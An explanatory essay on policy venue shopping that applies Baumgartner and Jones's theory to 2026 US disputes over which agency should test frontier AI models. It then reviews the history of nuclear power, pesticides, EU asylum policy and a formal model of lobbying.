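# Policy venue shopping and the choice of which agency handles AI

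## What a policy venue is and which US bodies could handle AI

Venue shopping is the attempt by an advocate, firm or official to move an issue to the institution most likely to decide it their way. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made it part of a general theory of policy change in the early 1990s. They had mainly American government in mind, because several of its bodies can often claim authority over the same problem.

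In spring 2026, Trump administration officials disagreed over who should test frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The Commerce Department already had a small testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, the White House official responsible for cybersecurity policy, proposed a new centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Commerce officials resisted, and an industry source told Axios there was a tug-of-war between the civilian and national security sides of government (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

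CAISI's name changes can cause confusion. It began in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Venues, images and monopolies

A policy venue is an institution, such as an agency, legislature, court or standards body, with authority to make binding or influential decisions on an issue. Cairney (2011), in the *Punctuated Equilibrium* chapter of *Understanding Public Policy*, defines venues more narrowly, as places where "authoritative decisions are made". The broader definition suits AI better. CAISI cannot order a company to do anything, but a bad result from its testers could embarrass a developer or alarm Congress, and that is enough to make people fight over who employs the testers.

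A policy image is the common understanding of an issue. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a mixture of fact and emotional appeal. People can see AI as an industry to promote, a consumer product or a weapon. Each image is partly true, and each makes a different venue seem suitable. When Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested in May 2026 that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", the image implied a licensing agency. Other officials quickly played down the remark, and Hassett soon told an interviewer that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI.

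Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly when one small set of institutions controls an issue and one favourable image of the issue supports that control. American civilian nuclear power had a policy monopoly for as long as people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Cairney explains that insiders protect a monopoly partly by making the subject look settled, dull or too technical for outsiders. As of December 2026, advanced AI has no policy monopoly in the United States, because several bodies are involved in governing it and none controls it.

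People shut out of a policy monopoly usually begin by trying to change minds inside it. If that fails, they have a reason to look for another venue, such as a congressional committee, a court or another level of government. An AI company is venue shopping when it expects a strict law from a state legislature and asks Congress to override the states. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, includes policymakers as well as advocacy groups in her definition, so an official who wants a different agency to take over an issue is also venue shopping.

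Venue change is a shift of authority from one venue to another, whether or not anyone sought it. One example is US crime policy in the 1960s, where no single person or group obviously caused the change. The federal government had played a modest part in criminal justice until press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime all increased together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which of the three trends was the primary cause. The states did not give up policing, and venue change often leaves two institutions sharing an issue that one of them used to handle alone.

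Baumgartner and Jones wrote in a 1991 article, which Hudson quotes in *Subsystem collapse*, that venue change "can lead to dramatic reversals in policy outcomes". In the 2006 essays, they and their colleagues add that an issue may reach the top of the national agenda and still produce little, because opponents weaken the reform at the decision stage. A shopper who gets an issue into a preferred venue may therefore still not get the policy they want.

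### Turf, capture and courtrooms

Agencies often claim territory for themselves, which differs from venue shopping, though the two can look alike. An agency making a turf claim wants jurisdiction, staff and budget, whichever way it would then decide, whereas a venue shopper wants a particular decision and will support another institution that seems more likely to make it. In the 2026 dispute, the Commerce officials who defended CAISI look at least partly like defenders of turf, while the National Cyber Director, who proposed a centre in an organisation other than his own, looks more like a venue shopper. Motives can be mixed, and outsiders rarely see them, but a fair test is whether the person has ever supported a venue that gave them no new authority.

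Regulatory capture is the process by which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The issue stays with the same agency, but the agency's behavior changes. If CAISI's testers, who depend on developers for access to models, slowly adopted the developers' view of acceptable risk, that would be capture. If the developers instead persuaded Congress to move testing from a stricter agency to CAISI, that would be venue shopping. Capture can also lead to venue shopping, since a captured agency attracts the industry and gives the industry's critics a reason to look elsewhere.

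Policy venue shopping differs from forum shopping, or judge shopping, in which a litigant files where a sympathetic judge is likely to hear the case. Intelligize's *Forum Shopping Debate Ties Stakeholders in Knots* gives the example of activists who challenged federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. They filed in Amarillo, Texas, to reach Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, an opponent of abortion who handles almost all the cases there. The practice is not confined to one party, and the Federalist Society's *Judge Shopping* lists civil rights advocates, corporations, environmental groups and state attorneys general among those who use it. These litigants choose among courts that have the same powers and apply the same federal law, whereas policy venue shoppers choose among institutions with quite different powers. Going to court instead of to an agency or Congress is therefore policy venue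 shopping, while choosing a court in Amarillo over one in Dallas is forum shopping.

### How the agency shapes the decision

The clearest illustration involves export controls, which restrict what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. On 12 June 2026 the administration issued an export control directive suspending any foreign national's access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it would therefore have to switch the models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

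A tool based on nationality therefore led to a general shutdown. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, examined the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce lifted them on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A consumer protection agency with the same concerns would have had to investigate the company and then sue it.

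An agency's mission, as well as its legal powers, affects how it would approach AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, exists to promote American innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, according to the Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports to advance security, foreign policy and economic goals. Given the same AI model, a NIST scientist would want a reliable way to measure what it can do, while an export control officer would want to know who abroad might get hold of it.

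No agency has all the expertise needed to assess AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, knows a great deal about hacking, and it was already testing Mythos in May 2026, according to Defense One (2026). Uren accepts that the intelligence agencies should help assess models but argues that they should not be in charge of it, because the NSA lacks comparable expertise in biological and chemical weapons. CAISI had a head start in building up the staff and equipment for testing.

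Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows how relying on one kind of expertise can narrow a policy's scope. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the NSA's director decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a benchmark that measures advanced cyber capabilities. On this wording, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would seem to fall outside the definition. It is hard to tell whether choosing the NSA narrowed the question to hacking or whether alarm about hacking led officials to choose the NSA, though both probably played a part.

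Agencies also differ in how much they keep secret, though placing work in a civilian agency does not guarantee openness. The order classifies the benchmarking process, which is normal for the NSA but would be odd for NIST, whose standards are useful only if people can read them. Yet CAISI became less open while still part of Commerce. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports in June that the unit had orders to stop publishing its test findings. By November it had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

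Agencies also listen to the people they deal with every day, who are mostly companies, engineers and academic scientists for NIST, and military commanders and other intelligence agencies for the NSA. The Commerce Department, which houses NIST, answers largely to congressional committees that hold open hearings, while the intelligence agencies answer to two committees that do much of their work behind closed doors. An advocacy group that depends on publicity will therefore prefer Commerce, and a company that dreads publicity will prefer an intelligence agency.

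### The candidates and their powers

Congress has enacted no law that gives any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Federal action has mostly consisted of agencies using their existing powers and considering whether they need more. The U.S. Code chapter for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, has headings for research institutes, coordination, an advisory committee and a research programme at the Energy Department, but none for a regulator. Even CAISI's basic duties, such as managing its testing agreements with developers, had no basis in statute when Transformer published *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

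Ten federal bodies are plausible homes for some or all of the work. As of December 2026 their positions are these.

| Body | Mission | What it can compel of an AI developer | Is its work public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI (Commerce) | Measurement, standards, model testing | Nothing; access to models depends on agreements | Standards yes; CAISSI has stopped publishing research |
| BIS (Commerce) | Export controls | A licence before controlled technology reaches a foreign country or foreign national; its reach over online use of a model is unsettled | Rules yes; licences and company files mostly no |
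| NSA (Defense) | Foreign signals intelligence; security of military and intelligence systems | No testing; it designates "covered frontier models", but developers take part voluntarily | Mostly classified; some security advice is public |
| ODNI | Coordination of the intelligence agencies | No testing | Mostly classified; some assessments are public |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Cybersecurity policy and coordination | Nothing | Strategies yes; testing framework no |
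| Energy Department | Nuclear security, national laboratories, research | No general testing; narrow powers over nuclear weapons information | Science largely yes; weapons work no |
| Treasury | Finance, sanctions, review of foreign investment | No testing; conditions on some foreign investments, and a bar on dealings with sanctioned parties | Sanctions lists yes; investment reviews no |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Cybersecurity of civilian agencies and critical infrastructure | No testing; its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies | Most alerts and directives yes |
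| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection and competition | Documents, testimony and written reports; it can sue over unfair or deceptive conduct but cannot require approval before release | Lawsuits and orders yes; investigations mostly no |
| White House science office | Science advice and research coordination | Nothing | Plans yes; advice to the president mostly no |

Cybersecurity is already split between two agencies. The NSA helps protect national security systems, which the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes as federal systems for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, handles the civilian side. Order 14409 puts Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and names it, with the NSA and CISA, to lead the work on frontier models. Commerce, acting through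 NIST, has only a consulting role in that work.

BIS and the FTC have the strongest means of forcing a developer to do something, but neither was built to judge whether a model is safe. The FTC has begun to explain how its old statute applies to AI models, in a March 2026 policy statement listed in AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*. NIST specializes in testing models but has weaker means of forcing developers to act, and it sees models because companies have agreed to show them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to do so in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*.

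Testing is voluntary on paper. Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. But that clause covers only one section, and the order leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. Ten days after the president signed it, the administration used export law against Anthropic. Later that month OpenAI agreed to let the government screen the users of its new model, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. OpenAI's reasons are not public, but a competitor had just lost the ability to sell its best products. A request from an agency with no power to compel carries more weight when another part of the same government can block a company's sales. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants mandatory disclosure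 and access to the courts whenever officials try to restrict a model, and wants Congress to be able to override the restriction.

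## Nuclear power and the first statement of the theory, 1946 to 1993

Baumgartner and Jones built on an argument that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), that the outcome of a political conflict depends on who joins it. In his account, the winning side tries to keep the conflict private because newcomers might upset a balance that already suits it, while the losing side has good reason to draw more people in. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, credit Schattschneider with calling the "scope of conflict", meaning who is involved, the "supreme instrument of power".

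The losing side in a conflict can widen it by appealing to the public. In their 1991 article *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, Baumgartner and Jones described "venue shopping by strategically-minded political actors" as a second way of getting an issue onto the agenda. Hudson reproduces the passage as *Issue Expansion*. Venue shopping can take much less effort, because winning over the public requires a simple message with emotional force, while a court or a congressional subcommittee may respond to a technical argument that would not interest the public.

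In the article, Baumgartner and Jones also argued more broadly that a single process, the interaction of policy images with policy venues, could explain decades of stability as well as sudden reversals. Their example was American civilian nuclear power, which also became the first full case study in their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*.

### What Baumgartner and Jones measured

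In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book, Baumgartner and Jones planned to follow eight issues over 50 to 80 years: nuclear power, pesticides, urban affairs, smoking, car safety, air transport, drug and alcohol abuse, and child abuse. They coded entries from the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, and from the *New York Times*. They also used records of congressional hearings, a directory of interest groups, stock indices and regulatory data. To see whether attention rose because a problem had become worse, they tracked the underlying social or economic problem with a further set of figures, which they called "reality checks".

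The crucial measure for nuclear power was the tone of press coverage. Negative articles began to outnumber positive ones by the 1970s, Cairney reports in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, and congressional attention became more hostile as more committees took up the subject. A related study, *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, covers every committee hearing on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and drug abuse from 1945 to 1986.

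Baumgartner and Jones mostly plotted trends and compared their timing. This can show that the press turned against nuclear power before Congress did, but not that one caused the other. Press tone is also not the same as public opinion. In 1971, 58% of Americans polled were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The people who ran the relevant institutions may have changed their minds well before most voters did.

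### The atomic monopoly

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to manage nuclear technology, then a government monopoly. In 1954 it let private companies in and gave the commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history published by the commission's successor, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that a single agency could not do all three properly. Safety usually came behind weapons and promotion. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

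The commission answered to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members came from both houses of Congress. Unlike most committees, it had few rivals with a claim on the same subject. It dominated the atomic programme from 1947 until the mid-1970s and made many basic decisions behind closed doors, according to *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1982). In 1951 the Senate gave three Joint Committee members seats on its appropriations committee whenever atomic spending came up, according to Power Magazine. The House never did the same, and its appropriators fought the Joint Committee for years.

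In 1956 Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the Atomic Energy Commission was moving too slowly, and they narrowly failed to pass a bill that would have made it build six pilot plants. The same year the commission granted a permit for an experimental type of reactor in Michigan despite the reservations of its own safety advisers, which started a bitter argument with the committee. But hardly anybody in either body doubted that the country should have nuclear power, so critics of the technology itself had no obvious venue for their objections.

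The image helped to keep it that way. Early press coverage was overwhelmingly favourable, and a *National Geographic* article of 1958 promised "a vastly different and better tomorrow for all mankind". Baumgartner later said in an interview that an industry's supportive institutions and image can crumble almost as quickly as they formed, but neither looked fragile in the mid-1960s. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they bought.

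### Dissent among the experts

The boom caused trouble inside the commission. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. Manufacturers were also designing plants of up to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had operated one larger than about 200.

The commission's outside safety advisers worried about what would happen if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the core melted. The commission set up a task force at their urging in 1966. It concluded the next year that molten fuel could break through the containment building if the emergency cooling system failed. Engineers had treated that building as the last line of defence, but safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which they had barely tested.

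In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model reactor core nine inches long, let the coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90% of that water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. A real core was 144 inches long and the plumbing was different, so the test did not prove that commercial reactors were unsafe. The commission nevertheless tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and hurriedly issued interim safety rules. When the news emerged, the secrecy made the commission look more interested in selling reactors than in checking them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969, attacked the rules, and scientists at the commission's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

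A second dispute concerned radiation from plants in normal operation. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the commission, claimed that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if everyone in the country received it, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The commission replied that the whole population could not be exposed to the dose allowed at a plant's boundary, and most radiation specialists agreed. Because Gofman and Tamplin were insiders, though, people outside the field found them credible. In June 1971 the commission nevertheless proposed keeping exposure near plants below 5% of natural background radiation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*.

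### New venues

The dispute over hot water may have damaged support for nuclear power as much as concerns about radiation did. Nuclear plants discharge warm cooling water, which can harm fish, and in the late 1960s conservationists asked the Atomic Energy Commission to regulate it. The commission replied that it had legal authority only over radiation. The courts agreed, but the refusal left a large movement that had been ambivalent about nuclear power to take its complaint elsewhere. *Sports Illustrated* accused the commission of letting power companies kill fish with hot water. Congress eventually gave the commission the authority, but by then many environmentalists opposed nuclear power altogether.

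Courts became more useful to those opponents after Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the commission was not complying with the act. The commission had to weigh environmental harm for itself and apply the law to projects it had already approved. Opponents could win such a case by showing that the commission had skipped a required step, without having to convince the judges that reactors were dangerous.

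States also tried to restrict nuclear power. In May 1969 Minnesota ordered a plant to limit its radioactive discharges to about 3% of what the Atomic Energy Commission allowed. Federal courts struck the limit down in 1971 because Congress had reserved radiation safety for the federal government. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds. A state's authority over nuclear power therefore depended on whether it treated the issue as one of economics or radiation safety. State utility commissions already had power over the economics, since they set electricity prices and could stop a utility from charging customers for an overpriced plant. Local governments used planning law to delay construction.

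Congressional rules made it easy for other committees to get involved. Only a committee with jurisdiction can take up a bill, but chairs have more freedom to hold hearings that consider no legislation. *Nonlegislative Hearings* argues that ambitious chairs use these hearings to claim an issue and to push a reluctant rival to act. *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) also found that particular committees approached issues with a marked bias, so a new committee was likely to ask new questions. By July 1974 even friends of the Joint Committee were proposing that it share more information with the rest of Congress, according to a document at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

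Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission that autumn. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated civilian reactors, while a separate agency took over research and weapons. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, those committees took up a matter that the Joint Committee would have expected to handle itself twenty years earlier. *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (U.S. Congress, 1980) records an October hearing held jointly by a Senate environment subcommittee and a House interior subcommittee.

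### The loop between image and venue

Baumgartner and Jones thought these events had reinforced one another. Suppose a critic stops talking about cheap electricity and describes a reactor as a threat to a river. A judge who applies environmental law, or a subcommittee responsible for wildlife, now has a reason to take an interest. They hold a hearing, which produces testimony, documents and headlines. The headlines spread the new image to more people, including officials in other institutions, who see that somebody respectable takes the complaint seriously and that they may get credit for acting on it. When they act, there are more headlines.

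The same loop can protect an industry. While people associated nuclear power with progress, wildlife committees saw no reason to examine it, and the only institutions that did wanted more of it. Those institutions produced mostly good news, which kept the other committees away. The book therefore distinguishes issues that arise amid enthusiasm from issues that arise amid criticism. Enthusiasm leads a government to build agencies and then leave them to the experts. The agencies outlast the public's interest, so an arrangement made in a few years of enthusiasm can last for decades.

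Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for long periods and then change quickly. In policy, most challenges to an established arrangement fail because its defenders answer each one and nobody else gets involved. Occasionally a challenge draws in one new institution, which draws in others, and the defenders cannot keep up. Even a quick change can take years. The nuclear monopoly took about a decade to break down, from the meltdown task force of 1966 to the end of the Joint Committee in 1977. Cairney notes that Baumgartner and Jones warn against identifying a punctuation with a single event.

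They later looked for the pattern in federal budgets from 1947 to 2003. If policy changed only by steady adjustment, the yearly changes in spending on each programme would form roughly a bell curve, with few extreme cases. On that assumption, Cairney would expect about 15 to 20 outliers among roughly 3,300 yearly changes, but 75 were increases of more than 160%. Most of the other changes were tiny. Elections alone do not seem to explain such jumps, because Baumgartner and colleagues report that more than half of the major American laws passed between 1947 and 1998 came without any change of party control. The budget figures are good evidence that policy moves in bursts, but much weaker evidence for the loop, since a war or a recession could produce the same curve without anyone changing venue.

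### Pesticides

Pesticides began in much the same position as nuclear power. After the Second World War, people associated pesticides with bigger harvests and the end of insect-borne disease. The Agriculture Department, the agriculture committees in Congress and the chemical industry jointly ran pesticide policy, and the Food and Drug Administration at first had no say in it.

Critics of nuclear power mostly warned of an accident that had not yet happened, whereas pesticides failed in public. In 1957 Agriculture Department officials convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed virtually the entire South from the air. That campaign and another large insect campaign failed badly. In 1959 the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a crop contaminated with pesticide residue, so a food safety agency was now judging a farm product. Press and congressional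 attention moved from the economic benefits of pesticides to their failures and health effects. By the late 1960s environmental groups had allies in Congress, the courts and state agencies, and enforcement increased steeply.

The pesticide industry lost a very comfortable regulatory arrangement and some products, but farmers went on buying pesticides and the industry survived. The same kind of venue change therefore probably cannot by itself explain what happened to reactor orders.

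### Costs and electricity demand

The decline of nuclear power has an obvious economic explanation. Reactors turned out to be expensive. General Electric and Westinghouse had started the boom by selling complete plants at fixed prices, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities had ordered large plants because they expected demand for electricity to keep doubling about every ten years. Many were still ordering reactors in 1972 and 1973, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and orders collapsed only in the middle of the decade, when growth in demand had stalled. This timing counts against the view that the new venues were the main cause of the decline. It counts even more against the popular belief that Three Mile Island caused it, since Cairney dates the last new plants to 1977, two years before the accident.

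But politics was partly responsible for the costs. Walker and Wellock found that utilities at first resisted paying for cooling towers, then changed their minds because lawsuits, delays and bad publicity were costing them more. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, observed in the early 1980s that hearings had multiplied and regulation had become tougher as public opinion turned against nuclear power. A utility that had to satisfy a federal regulator, a judge and a state commission was bound to pay for some of their demands. Opponents did not cause every delay, though. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months by 1970, largely because the commission had too few staff for the number of applications and the plants had become harder to assess.

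France, by comparison, cancelled only two plants, and by 2000 nuclear power supplied more than three-quarters of its electricity. French opponents had fewer institutions to appeal to, which fits the theory. But France also had a single state-owned utility that built standard designs, and little oil or gas of its own, so it would probably have built more reactors than the United States anyway.

Baumgartner and Jones's general answer to this kind of objection is that real conditions do not by themselves decide what governments attend to. Issues come and go, they wrote in the 1993 book, "without important changes in the nature of the issues themselves". On this view, the high costs of reactors became a political problem only once there were institutions willing to treat them as one. This persuasively explains why regulation became stricter and why the Joint Committee disappeared. It also matches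 the 1991 article's definition of "subsystem collapse", quoted by Hudson, as a change that lets interests unsympathetic to an industry into the policy process "in critical ways". That definition concerns who takes part in decisions and does not predict sales.

In their proposal for the book, they went further and promised to show how powerful economic interests "can be defeated". The nuclear case only partly supports this. The change of venue ended the industry's control over its own regulation and added to its costs, but a utility with flat demand in 1975 had good reason to cancel a reactor no matter which committee oversaw the industry.

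## Later tests of who shops for venues and whether it pays

Baumgartner and Jones followed nuclear power through several decades and inferred from the record what its critics had been trying to do. Most researchers who tested the theory after 1993 started with the people choosing a venue, asking who shops and how they pick. Fewer asked whether a new venue gets the shopper a better policy, which is much harder to measure.

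### Officials who went around their own courts

The critics of nuclear power were mostly outsiders, but people who already run a policy can shop for venues too. In *European Integration and Migration Policy*, Guiraudon (2000) studied how European governments came to co-operate on migration and asylum from the early 1980s. Interior ministry officials wanted tighter controls, but at home high courts blocked some of their plans, organisations that helped migrants campaigned against them, and ministries of labour and social affairs expected a say in new laws. So the officials took the subject to European working groups made up largely of people like themselves. In a 1999 version of the paper, Guiraudon called these forums "largely intergovernmental and secretive".

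*The development of the EU asylum policy* (Kaunert and Léonard, 2012) explains why the new venue suited the officials. Under the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union, national governments dominated decisions on asylum. The European Court of Justice had no role, and governments only had to inform and consult the European Parliament. The treaty also separated asylum from employment and social affairs, which kept the people responsible for those subjects out of the discussion. Campaign groups had mostly organised within single countries and found it harder to follow what was happening.

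Guiraudon's evidence about the officials' motive is strong, because they had lost particular policy disputes at home and chose a forum that excluded the people who had defeated them. But the European agreements of the 1990s had little practical effect, so in 2000 it was too early to say whether the move had benefited them.

Kaunert and Léonard returned to the question twelve years later. They examined the main asylum laws the EU adopted after 1999: four directives setting minimum standards and a regulation that determines which country handles an application. They counted a provision as restrictive if it reduced asylum seekers' rights, the grounds on which people could claim asylum or the fairness of the procedure. They found that, on balance, the laws had raised standards. One directive extended protection to people fleeing persecution by groups other than governments, and France and Germany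 had to add new grounds for protection to their laws. Countries with more generous rules could keep them, and there was no conclusive evidence that these countries had lowered their standards to the European minimum.

The EU changed as a venue after the officials began using it. The Amsterdam Treaty, in force from 1999, let the European Commission propose asylum laws and gave the Court of Justice a limited role. Ten years later the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament an equal say with governments, widened the Court's jurisdiction and made a charter of fundamental rights binding. The Commission, Parliament and Court were all more sympathetic to refugees than interior ministers were. In 2003 the British Home Secretary, David Blunkett, called for Britain to withdraw from the Geneva Convention on refugees. But Britain had signed up to EU directives that rested on the convention, and leaving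 the EU appeared to be the only way out.

Kaunert and Léonard judged only the legal treatment of people who had already applied for asylum. They deliberately left out border policy, which affects how many people can reach Europe and apply. A minister who wanted fewer asylum seekers could therefore lose the argument over legal standards and still reduce their number through border policy. Kaunert and Léonard also wrote before the refugee crisis of 2015. Other researchers interpreted the same period differently, including Maurer and Parkes, who argued in 2007 that the Amsterdam Treaty had not moved asylum policy away from its emphasis on security and control.

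Even so, the European case exposes a weakness in the idea of venue shopping. A shopper picks a venue for the people who currently run it and the rules they follow, and both can change. Kaunert and Léonard add that the shoppers may change too, since years of working together can alter what governments want.

### Habit, identity and learning

The officials Guiraudon studied seem to have chosen their venues deliberately. Pralle found a less orderly process among campaigners who took a dispute over Canadian forests to an international audience. She supports Baumgartner and Jones's theory but argues that researchers had made venue shopping look more calculated than it is. Some groups learned whether a venue was any good only by trying it.

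They also chose venues that suited their own organisations. For example, the leaders of a group whose members joined to protest may be reluctant to spend those members' donations on a lawsuit, even if a lawyer gives them good odds. A group founded by lawyers may sue out of habit.

Campaigners can also change venue because they have changed their minds about the problem. A campaigner who lobbies a provincial government because she blames it for logging may later decide that the cause is foreign demand for timber. She then has a reason to go abroad, even if the provincial government has not become less friendly. Pralle calls this policy learning, and concludes that learning, experiment and organisational identity all affect how often groups shop for venues, and so how quickly policy changes. Ley and Weber (2015) later made adaptation central to their account of how newly formed groups choose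 venues.

Pralle's study covers a single case, so it can show that these motives exist but not how common they are. It still makes evidence of behaviour harder to interpret, because if a group always goes to court, another lawsuit does little to show that it compared the court with other venues.

### What Congress learns from being lobbied

A lobbyist who goes to Congress when a friendly agency was available also reveals that the agency was not good enough, and legislators can draw conclusions from that. In *Whose Ear to Bend?*, Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty (2006) built a formal model of this signal.

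The model has three players: an interest group, an agency and a legislature. The group and the agency both know the true state of the world, such as how serious a problem is. The legislature can find out only by paying for hearings. The group moves first and can take its request to the agency, take it to the legislature or make no request. If it goes to the agency, the agency sets whatever policy it likes best. If it goes to the legislature, the legislators decide whether to hold hearings and then set policy. If it makes no request, the existing policy continues.

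*Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?* (Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty 2005), the working paper behind the article, illustrates this with a numerical example. The existing policy is zero. A problem may be small or large and may call for a move up or down from zero, with equal probability. These are the sizes of the move each player would like.

| Problem | Probability | Group | Legislature | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
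| Small | 80% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Large | 20% | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the policy it gets and the policy it wanted. Hearings cost the legislature 2.

The group takes small problems to the agency, which gives it exactly what it wants. It takes large problems to the legislature, because the agency would do too little. Legislators who hear from the group therefore know that the problem is large, but not which way to move policy. Leaving policy at zero would give them a loss of 1.8 squared, or 3.24. Holding hearings reduces the loss to 2, so they hold them. Including the small problems, which the agency handles slightly differently from how legislators would like, their average loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.408.

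Without the agency, if legislators always held hearings, the group would bring them every problem, and most problems are small. Legislators would lose less on average by doing nothing than by holding a hearing, so they never hold one, and their average loss is 1.296.

In this example, an expert agency makes the legislature hold more hearings. This matters for the nuclear research, which used congressional hearings as a sign that committees were contesting an issue. Hearings may increase because a committee is trying to take an issue away from an agency, but also because the agency is dealing with routine requests and lobbyists are bringing Congress only the important ones.

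Boehmke and colleagues conclude from a second example that a legislature can be better off with an agency that disagrees with it. Most earlier models of delegation had found that legislatures should give power to officials who think as they do. In the example, the agency is replaced with one whose preferred response to a small problem is 0.89, closer to the legislature's 0.9. The group would now get slightly more from an informed legislature than from the agency, so it would take every problem to the legislature if it expected hearings. Once it did that, hearings would no longer be worth holding.

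But the conclusion depends on how the group behaves. If the group expected no hearings and took every problem, large or small, to the original agency, the legislature's average loss on the same figures would be about 0.14, much lower than the 0.408 when it holds hearings on large problems. With the like-minded agency, the loss would be about 0.13. The example is good evidence that a choice of venue can carry information, but it only weakly supports the idea that legislators should want agencies that disagree with them.

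Boehmke and colleagues apply the model to the FTC. They report that the agency got its power over deceptive advertising through a compromise between consumer advocates, who wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have it, and industry, which would accept regulation but not by the FDA. For decades afterwards the FTC mostly pursued one company at a time. In 1969 two reports, one by volunteers organised by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, accused it of failing to enforce the law. New leaders replaced many of its lawyers, and in 1971 it began to make rules for whole industries, first requiring petrol pumps to display accurate octane levels.

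In 1975 Congress confirmed the FTC's power to make such rules, gave the public more opportunity to comment on them and paid some groups to take part. Boehmke and colleagues think the payments encouraged consumer groups to lobby the FTC, so that when a group lobbied Congress instead, Congress could take it seriously. The explanation is ingenious, but they fitted it to past events. Their own account contains a simpler one, that members of Congress thought consumer protection would win them votes. They also acknowledge that leaving out the president is perhaps their model's most important shortcoming, and President Nixon had publicly called for the FTC's revival.

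### Surveys and lobbying records

*Shopping in the political arena* (2012), by Holyoke, Brown and Henig, surveyed advocates concerned with charter schools, which receive public money but operate more independently than ordinary public schools. The survey covered three states, where the advocates could lobby state lawmakers, local ones or both. Such a survey can compare many groups facing similar choices, unlike a case study of why one group chose one venue.

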